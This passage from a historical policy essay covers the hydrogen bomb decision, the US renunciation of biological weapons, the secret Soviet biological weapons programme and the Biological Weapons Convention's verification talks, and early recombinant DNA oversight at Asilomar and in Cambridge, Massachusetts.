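| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen device | 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT) |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", a bomb that used some fusion fuel | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb easily adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
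| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

York imagined that the United States had renounced the Super but kept improving its fission bombs, while the Soviet Union continued its own hydrogen bomb work. The Soviet Union would still have tested Joe 4 in August 1953, but the American fission bomb King would already have matched it. Alarmed by the test, Washington would have started a crash programme with more political support and better computers than in 1950, as well as data from the booster tests. York estimated that the United States would have tested its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

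In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviets test their hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did in reality, so the United States is at most about five months behind. York thought such a gap would not have mattered, because countries usually need several years to turn a first test into a large arsenal and the United States had more production capacity. In his "most probable" world, the Soviets do not test one until 1957 or 1958, because they lack the example of the American Mike test and whatever they might have learned from its fallout. He also saw a chance, though much less than even, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have agreed to stop before either side had the weapon.

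York wrote long before Soviet weapons scientists could publish their own histories, which weaken the case for his "most probable" world. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) dates the start of a major, high-priority Soviet effort to the successful test of August 1949, before Truman made his decision. German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet project in 1952, wrote in 1996 that his colleagues overcame a four-year American head start and caught up in 1955. According to the abstract of one part of his history, *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), espionage helped the early theoretical work, but Soviet scientists arrived at many important ideas independently. Goncharov helped develop Soviet weapons, so he had some reason to stress their originality. If he is right, though, American restraint might have delayed the Soviet bomb very little, leaving Eisenhower and Khrushchev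 little time to reach an agreement.

A Soviet test in 1955 is no worse than York's worst plausible case, which he thought the United States could survive comfortably. The weaker part of his argument is the American timetable. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made Mike possible while Teller's colleagues were finishing calculations for George, a 1951 test that the United States had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without George, the idea might have come later, at a time no one could have predicted. The Soviet Union might then have been the only country with the weapon for a few years.

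Even so, the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have built more bombs like King. By the cube-root rule, King would have destroyed an area about 30% as large as a three-megaton bomb would. York's claim that waiting would not have left the country defenceless is therefore fairly sound. But he did not show that a president could have survived the political consequences of waiting, and Bundy, who found the technical argument persuasive, rejected York's case for that reason.

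The government had another chance to wait in 1952. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, urged Acheson to seek a test ban before Mike exploded, after which it would be too late to keep the weapon from existing. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum, and nobody put Bush's idea to Truman. When someone suggested, for unrelated reasons, delaying the test until after that November's election, Truman took it as an attempt to let politics affect national security.

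### The weakness of secret advice

According to *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the committee to "advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters". The committee could not refuse or delay a project. This had seldom mattered, because the commissioners almost always followed its technical advice. But the hydrogen bomb also raised questions of war, diplomacy and morality, which the commissioners passed to Truman. He alone had the authority to decide, just as the president alone still has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

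The scientists' advice reached Truman through a divided Commission and then a divided three-man committee, while McMahon and the Joint Chiefs could make their case to him directly. Secrecy put the scientists at a further disadvantage. They had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but they obeyed the order to keep their report secret, so they could not look for allies. Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. A subcommittee of McMahon's committee visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos, where the weapon's leading advocates worked, and returned eager for an immediate programme. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department and opposed the weapon, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

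The power to refuse might not have preserved the committee's position for long, because a president with the support of Congress could have changed the law. Giving the committee the power to delay, or requiring the president to answer its report in writing, would have been harder to object to and might have forced someone to study Fermi and Rabi's proposal.

Advisers also need protection after they lose an argument. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, dismissed that charge as irrelevant but still concluded that anyone who advised on such matters must sincerely believe that the country needed the strongest possible offensive weapons.

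## Nixon, Brezhnev and biological weapons, 1969–1992

In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee hoped that American restraint over the hydrogen bomb would set an example to other countries. Truman never tested that hope, but Richard Nixon came close to doing so with biological weapons, which spread disease organisms or toxins (poisons that living things produce). Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. By the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a huge expansion of its own programme, and it continued the work in secret after signing a treaty that banned it.

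### The review of 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, mostly out of public view. Controversy over chemical weapons drew attention to the biological program. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas nearby, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, recommended that the National Security Council examine the chemical and biological programmes immediately, according to the document summaries in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then advised Nixon to order an overall study. Officials from several departments and agencies worked on it until November.

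Critics of the biological programme argued that the United States did not need it because American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and could be used to answer one. Biological weapons were also of little use on a battlefield, since they work slowly, depend on the weather, and may spread disease to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries. They were cheap enough for poor countries to copy, which a nuclear power had good reason to discourage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind and worried about what Soviet scientists might be developing.

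On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation, and would destroy its stocks. He kept chemical weapons. His formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, instructed officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer separately to a chemical warfare programme, which would deter chemical attacks, and a "Biological Research Program". This research was to be defensive, but it could cover offensive questions that scientists had to answer to plan a defence. The exception was reasonable, but it made American intentions harder for outsiders to judge.

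The announcement left out toxins. The Army classed them as chemicals because they are not alive, and wanted to keep them. After members of Congress pointed out the omission, Nixon extended the renunciation in February 1970 to all toxins, including any that chemists might learn to synthesise. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the destruction of the American stocks to 1971 and 1972.

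### Why Nixon gave them up

Nixon's temperament explains little about his decision to give up biological weapons. In October 1969, a month before the announcement, he had secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten the Soviet Union into helping end the war in Vietnam. He took that risk with far more dangerous weapons, so it is hard to argue that caution led him to give up biological ones. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If Nixon believed that, the programme offered him almost no gain, and a leader would have closed it whatever his tolerance for risk.

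Doubts about military usefulness therefore probably carried the most weight. However, Jonathan Tucker points out in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a mass scale. He finds it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile countries, and that Nixon renounced biological weapons partly to mislead those countries into thinking they were not worth the effort. The two explanations are compatible, because a weapon can kill a great many people and still add little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads.

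The military arguments had also been available to Lyndon Johnson, who kept the programme. Politics helps explain why the decision came in 1969. Tucker thinks Vietnam was a likely factor, since the United States faced intense criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides there. Nixon could present himself as a peacemaker by giving up a weapon that his commanders hardly wanted, while keeping everything they were using in the war. He also asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but maintained that it did not cover tear gas and herbicides.

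The decision on toxins supports the same conclusion. Nixon could have kept them by accepting the Army's classification, but an exception would have undermined his first announcement for a small military gain.

Nixon's case meets more of the criteria for whether a leader mattered than Truman's does. The Joint Chiefs had recommended a different policy, the government could have carried out that policy, and Nixon's change has lasted. But Hubert Humphrey, whom Nixon had narrowly beaten in 1968, was a long-standing supporter of arms control and might well have done the same. The review also contributed to the decision. Nixon's staff had the agencies set out competing options, including the one the Joint Chiefs opposed, whereas Truman had received a recommendation that three men had negotiated among themselves.

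### What the treaty of 1972 forbids

Until then, diplomats had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not keep equipment for delivering such agents in war, or transfer any of these to others. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may hold a dangerous organism to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

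Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. Other accounts say the draft never provided for on-site verification. The final treaty did not include on-site verification. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

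The treaty omitted verification for practical reasons. Much of the equipment used to make biological weapons can also make vaccines, so an inspector who found it would still have to judge its owners' intentions. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and thought they were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, so it saw little risk in a treaty it could not check. This was a serious misjudgement, because Soviet officials thought differently about what biological weapons might become.

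### How Soviet biologists won support for a new programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes this to senior officers' view that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and to the weakness of Soviet biology. The field was weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics and had it suppressed until 1964. According to one scientist who later worked in the programme, the military command considered closing it.

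Yefim Smirnov and Yuri Ovchinnikov changed the programme's prospects. Smirnov, a general, had run it since 1954 and wanted to save it. Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties. In the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders at the top of the Soviet state.

Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering would make it possible to create disease agents better suited to war than any found in nature, and that the American military was likely to do so. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, said Ovchinnikov had made this case to the party's Central Committee in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. The memorandum was reportedly modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme. Pasechnik had not read it, but friends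 at the Academy had described it to him.

The technology was still largely unproven. American scientists published the first recombinant DNA experiments only in 1972 and 1973, and soon began to write civilian safety rules for such work. Few people in the Soviet government could have judged Ovchinnikov's forecast, because Lysenko's influence had left even most Soviet microbiologists ignorant of molecular biology.

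Several scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg, for their joint history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons but wanted influence, and money for the laboratories he favoured. According to one story, possibly invented, he said the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon. Most of the former weapons scientists whom the two historians interviewed considered him the most important advocate of the new programme. Unlike Oppenheimer's committee, which had argued against a new weapon, Ovchinnikov, the leading Soviet adviser on biology, had found that a weapon was the best way to fund his science.

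### What Brezhnev decided

Brezhnev was cautious by temperament, at least about weapons of mass destruction. Andrian Danilevich, a senior general, told American researchers after the Cold War that Brezhnev disliked thinking about nuclear weapons and trembled when a military exercise required him to decide whether to use them. Because of this discomfort, he left such questions to the minister of defence, who was free to decide what forces the country needed.

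The defence analyst Vitaly Tsygichko gave a similar account. The General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, defined the threats to the country and chose the weapons to meet them, and the Politburo seldom challenged it. Military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for projects they wanted. Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff probably made the real decision about using genetic engineering for weapons, rather than the Politburo.

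Brezhnev still mattered because subordinates followed his preferences. Soviet officials said "there is an opinion" to mean that the leader favoured something and nobody should question it. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov persuaded Brezhnev that biotechnology was important, and that the General Staff could then apply it to weapons without much resistance. He also raises the possibility that Brezhnev had a political motive. A large secret weapons programme may have reassured colleagues who thought he was too conciliatory as he improved relations with the United States. The Soviet documents on the decision remain classified, and the scientists who later talked about the programme did not have the clearance to know how the leadership had reached it.

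If Danilevich's account is right, a leader's dread of terrible weapons can make them more likely to be built. In his account, Brezhnev's dread led him to avoid the subject and leave it to officials whose careers depended on building such weapons.

No outside body could make up for Brezhnev's lack of interest. He governed through party committees, so his regime was less personalist than Stalin's, but very few committee members knew about the programme. The programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. This secrecy meant that there was no committee to oppose it, whereas in Washington secrecy had only put Oppenheimer's committee at a disadvantage.

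### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the Convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates the organisation to 1973 and describes it as a civilian vaccine and drug company that served as a cover for weapons work. It had some forty research and production facilities, about a dozen of them large. Roughly half its staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes.

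Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, including those under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. That total is hard to reconcile with forty in Biopreparat alone, perhaps because the sources defined a facility differently. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if a major war with the United States seemed near. Together they could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year.

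The programme's purpose is less clear than its size. Former scientists supposed that the General Staff wanted to use the weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China, whose enormous population worried Soviet planners. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, which suggests that Europe and China were the main targets. He also found that in 1990, after almost twenty years, the stockpiles still contained only organisms that scientists had not genetically modified, and none of Ovchinnikov's new class of weapon.

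Soviet citizens bore some of the risk without knowing it. In 1937 a scientist working on a plague vaccine at the military's biological institute unknowingly infected himself and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two people. All three died. In response, the authorities moved the institute to an island far from the capital, which protected Moscow but left people elsewhere in danger.

A much worse accident followed in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet doctors later reported 64 deaths, and outside investigators counted a few more. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the officials who understood what had happened had the most reason to hide it. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Kissinger to end the American programme in 1969, led a team that eventually showed most of the victims had lived or worked in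 a narrow zone downwind of the facility. The Soviet programme continued after the accident without slowing.

### Leaders who could not stop it

Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces but did not close the biological weapons programme. Politburo papers that Leitenberg cites show that he knew about it. In 1986 the leadership began discussing whether to destroy the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. After Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, American and British officials had detailed evidence of the programme. They raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

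Leitenberg's explanation is mostly that Gorbachev had limited power over the military. Military officials habitually lied to him. By then he was also dealing with food shortages, demands for independence in several republics, and hardliners whose support he needed. A fight with the army over a programme the public had never heard of would have hurt him politically, and admitting the programme existed would have meant admitting years of cheating.

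Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of an independent Russia, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident. In 1992, under American pressure, he publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Convention, and that the programme had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. According to Leitenberg, he dismissed none of them and soon lost interest.

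In September 1992, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological facilities to visitors. Talks on how to arrange the visits ended in 1996 without result. Western aid helped convert many of Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work, but three military institutes stayed closed to outsiders. According to Zilinskas, Russia went back to denying the offensive programme after Vladimir Putin took power. Outsiders therefore cannot say whether or when the whole programme ended.

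### Did the renunciation look like a trick?

Some people argue that Nixon's decision made matters worse because Soviet officials thought it was a deception, and there is evidence that many of them did distrust it. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

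American agencies had also given Soviet intelligence a reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed it false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The messages reached Moscow while Soviet officials were deciding on the expansion of their own programme.

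Even so, he concludes that the false messages did not affect the decision. He interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and found no mention of the messages in Central Committee papers. The interviews are better evidence than the papers, which date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. He also notes that Soviet intelligence never identified where the supposed American work was taking place.

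The order of events also counts against the claim. Zilinskas cites the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, who found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programmes. The Soviet leadership was therefore responding to American work two years before Nixon ended it. The health minister's visit came after the decision to expand, and the KGB briefings were for people who already worked in the programme, so both are better evidence of how officials justified the work than of why it began.

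Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement may for a while have strengthened the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons useless, since the Americans now appeared to agree with them. This gave Smirnov a reason to insist that the Americans were lying. His case would have been easier to make if the United States had openly continued its programme.

Some Soviet leaders may instead have believed Nixon. Senior intelligence officials probably had enough raw information to know that the American programme had closed. In that case the Soviet Union had a chance to develop weapons that the United States neither had nor expected, and Zilinskas thinks this potential for surprise was part of their appeal. This is a more serious objection to unilateral restraint, because it would apply even if everyone trusted the country that had stopped. But new weapons would still have been attractive if the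 United States had kept a stockpile, and Ovchinnikov's case rested on fear of American science, which Nixon's order did not reduce.

The renunciation was therefore probably not a cause of the Soviet expansion, though it gave Soviet officials a convenient story. It did not reassure them either, because letting journalists watch the Americans destroy their stocks could not prove that no university or company laboratory was doing weapons work.

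### Attempts to add verification

Yeltsin's admission was evidence that the Convention needed stronger checks. From 1995, the Convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft. It said the measures would not catch a government determined to cheat and would expose American defence research and companies' commercial secrets. That December, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks collapsed.

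The first objection was serious, since Soviet laboratories had hidden weapons work behind real medical research. Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could still make cheating slower, more expensive and harder to hide. It is hard to say how much the decision depended on Bush. American agencies and drug companies had raised similar concerns under Bill Clinton, so Al Gore might have asked for changes too, but he would probably have been less willing to abandon the talks.

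The Convention has 189 members but still no independent body that could check on them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, prepared a draft final report for a session in December 2025 (BWC Working Group, 2025, *Draft final report of the Working Group*), but the delegates did not adopt it. They agreed only on a procedural report that recorded such things as the list of documents, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025).

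A further session in February 2026 produced another procedural report and what CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) calls "modest progress". Delegates met again in August. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on plans for a body to review new science and technology, including how often it would report. Governments remained deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and knowledge. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers.

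By then the group had five of its planned negotiating days left. The United Nations' *Session Program* scheduled the group's tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, before a 2027 conference at which all the members are due to review the Convention.

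## Recombinant DNA and the first review boards

In the early 1970s, while Yuri Ovchinnikov was telling Soviet leaders that genetic engineering would produce new weapons, American biologists asked one another to stop some genetic engineering work, though no president had told them to. Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter were in office while the rules took shape but had little to do with them. The politician who fought hardest over recombinant DNA was the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

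### The scientists' pause

To copy foreign DNA, a researcher usually joins it to a vector, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry). The vector goes into a host bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that a host carrying dangerous genes, such as those from a tumour virus, might escape and settle in people.

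In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other prominent researchers published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The researchers also asked for an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year.

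The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most of the participants were molecular biologists, and by then they were discussing how to resume the work rather than whether to. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved.

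| Containment | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting unidentified pieces of primate DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened hosts and vectors |
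| High | Work that could produce a severe danger to people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |
| None adequate yet | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA that contains toxin genes | Defer the experiment |

Primate DNA ranked high because it was more likely than the DNA of a distant species to contain hidden viruses that could infect humans. The deferred group also included cultures of more than 10 litres whose products might be harmful.

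The precautions combined physical barriers with biological ones, which were hosts and vectors that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A better biological barrier could justify simpler physical containment. Berg and colleagues thought the weakened organisms might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they called their rankings provisional. They knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them do so.

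The advisory committee used these ideas to draft guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and ranked weakened bacteria on a separate scale. On that scale, "EK2" meant a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The rules bound NIH-funded researchers but not private companies.

### An alarmed mayor

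Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in its biology building. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified pages in February 1976, describing a plan to "renovate" space without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came, but several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary showed to Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

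Vellucci knew nothing about molecular biology, but he had plenty of experience fighting Harvard. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, and the threat helped get better buses from the university. He believed in constant pressure on the universities because they could be useful to the city, and attacking them was popular with his voters. He also had reasons to take the danger seriously. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where other people had long decided which hazards residents would live beside, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease contracted at work.

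Vellucci called a hearing for the day the NIH happened to release its guidelines. "An extremely small microorganism can be just as destructive as a full scale monster", he wrote in a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. High school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land". Vellucci asked why scientists could not do the research in a P4 laboratory far from any town. When a Harvard biochemist assured him the research was safe, he recalled waking as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

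After another hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which it later extended for another three months. *Current Opinion*, from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that opposed the laboratory, reported at the time that the moratorium applied only to P3 and P4 experiments. Some later accounts say it covered all recombinant DNA work.

### The citizens' board

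The council also asked for an Experimentation Review Board and left its design to the city manager, James Sullivan. In a letter to the council dated 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), he described two designs he had rejected. He thought that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of scientists would suffer from the dispute that had caused the problem, since experts without a fixed opinion would be hard to find.

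Sullivan chose residents from different parts of the city. They included a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, an infectious disease doctor, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist close to Science for the People. The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from the biohazard committees of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but it could only advise the city's health commissioner.

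The members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how they cross-examined experts from both sides over five months. Scheffler compares the board to a citizens' court that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The members can't have applied that standard literally, because nobody could have met it in 1976.

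The board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the board wanted EK2 bacteria in all P3 experiments, a combination he thought would be safe enough for P4 work. Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by another 90 days and got 30.

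On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Even Vellucci supported it. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and added these requirements:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, and try to detect whether host bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers.
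- Each institution's biohazard committee needed a technician and an outside community member whom the city approved.
- Experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 were illegal.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

The halt lasted seven months. It barely delayed Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had P3 space. The ordinance restricted some work for longer. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to his provost that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The health commissioner was unsympathetic. He thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, the rule gave scientists a reason to create them.

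### Would a calmer politician have done better?

Cambridge's city manager provides some evidence of how a calmer official would have responded. Before the hearings, the manager had said the city need not get involved because nobody had raised a health issue about the laboratory. Without Mayor Vellucci, there would probably have been no board. The moratorium passed by one vote, so a different mayor could easily have changed the outcome.

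But the features that won over both Wald and Meselson came from Sullivan, who kept committed advocates from dominating the board and gave it time and access to information. Vellucci's alarm seems to have helped get a board created but to have been of little use in designing it. He responded to the board's report by seeking a longer halt. If he had picked the members himself, he might well have chosen people who agreed with him, and Harvard would have had good reason to ignore them.

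It is also unclear how alarmed Vellucci was. In 1982 a biotechnology company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to move to Cambridge. Its chief executive later recalled Vellucci telling him in private, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here." In 1976 the city's residents had faced the risk while Harvard got most of the benefit, but by 1982 the city stood to gain taxes and jobs from the technology. Several more years without a disaster may have reassured him too. Incentives and experience explain his change of position at least as well as his temperament does.

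Cambridge nearly lost its rules after the panic passed. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed them, and by 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The city revived both after Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, asked to open a laboratory there in 1980. Biogen wanted predictable rules, and one of its executives wrote that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought", while the surrounding towns were uncertain. The Genetics Institute ran into that uncertainty in Somerville, which had never regulated the technology. About 200 residents came to a meeting on its proposed laboratory, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site.

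Spotts, in *Science, Technology, and the Public*, cites a former MIT dean who believed the tough but workable rules had helped draw companies to Cambridge. But according to Biogen's own papers, its scientific advisers thought being near Harvard or MIT was essential, so the rules probably only helped the company settle in a place it already wanted.

### Congress and the national committee

In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to extend federal rules to private laboratories. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to regulate the research. The Carter administration also favoured legislation. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, fearing a new bureaucracy and a patchwork of stricter local rules. They also had new evidence from a June workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease concluded that the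 standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, and none of the bills became law. The lobbying and the reassuring evidence came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

That left the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee as the main national forum. Most of its early members were biomedical researchers. It advised the director of the NIH, who made the decisions and could enforce them by withholding grants. This gave the NIH a lot of power over universities but almost none over companies, although many companies chose to follow the guidelines.

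The NIH loosened the rules from the late 1970s as experience accumulated. It exempted some experiments, cut duplicate reviews and handed more decisions to committees at each institution, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and the NIH committee was partly winding down. The committee took on a new role reviewing experiments that put DNA into human patients, and considered the first one in 1989.

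Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, trace how that role ended. In 2013 a committee that Gostin chaired advised keeping national review only for truly novel proposals. The NIH adopted this in 2016, and about 1% of proposals then qualified. It ended the reviews in 2019. A successor committee discussed emerging technologies but had no approval role. In May 2025 its members learned that the Trump administration was closing it to improve efficiency, and they last met on 29 September 2025. The original committee had lost its work largely because gene therapy had become familiar, but closing its successor also removed a public forum for technologies that were still unfamiliar.

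### Criticisms of Asilomar

People have repeatedly cited Asilomar as a model for handling newer disputes, including the one over editing human embryos. But Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science have long criticised it as insular, because the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments. Science for the People made this complaint in a 1975 open letter to the participants, arguing that the public should take part because laboratories affect a wider community. A technician or neighbour might face the same danger as the scientists but have no part in the discoveries or prizes.

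One reply is that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves, even though this set back their own work, and that few other people then understood the research well enough to do so. This justifies the 1974 letter better than it justifies leaving the public out of later decisions. The Cambridge board showed that lay people could master the evidence in a few months and reach a verdict that most scientists could accept. The loosening of the rules suggests that Asilomar's participants had, if anything, overestimated the danger. They were still lucky, since they had set the rules before anyone knew how large the danger was.

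Asilomar also left out deliberate misuse. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the discussion was about accidental release and that people completely ignored bioterrorism. By the time of the conference, the Soviet programme had been recruiting molecular biologists for several years. Defenders can answer that laboratory safety rules would not have stopped a government, and that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Convention had no verification, so neither process offered a way to find out what Soviet biologists were doing.

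The ethics of altering living things also got little attention. Even the Cambridge board considered the "philosophical issues" outside its task. A narrow agenda made agreement easier, and the participants could act on containment right away, but not on the larger questions. Congress did not create a body to address those questions, so no institution was clearly responsible for them.

### Mirror bacteria

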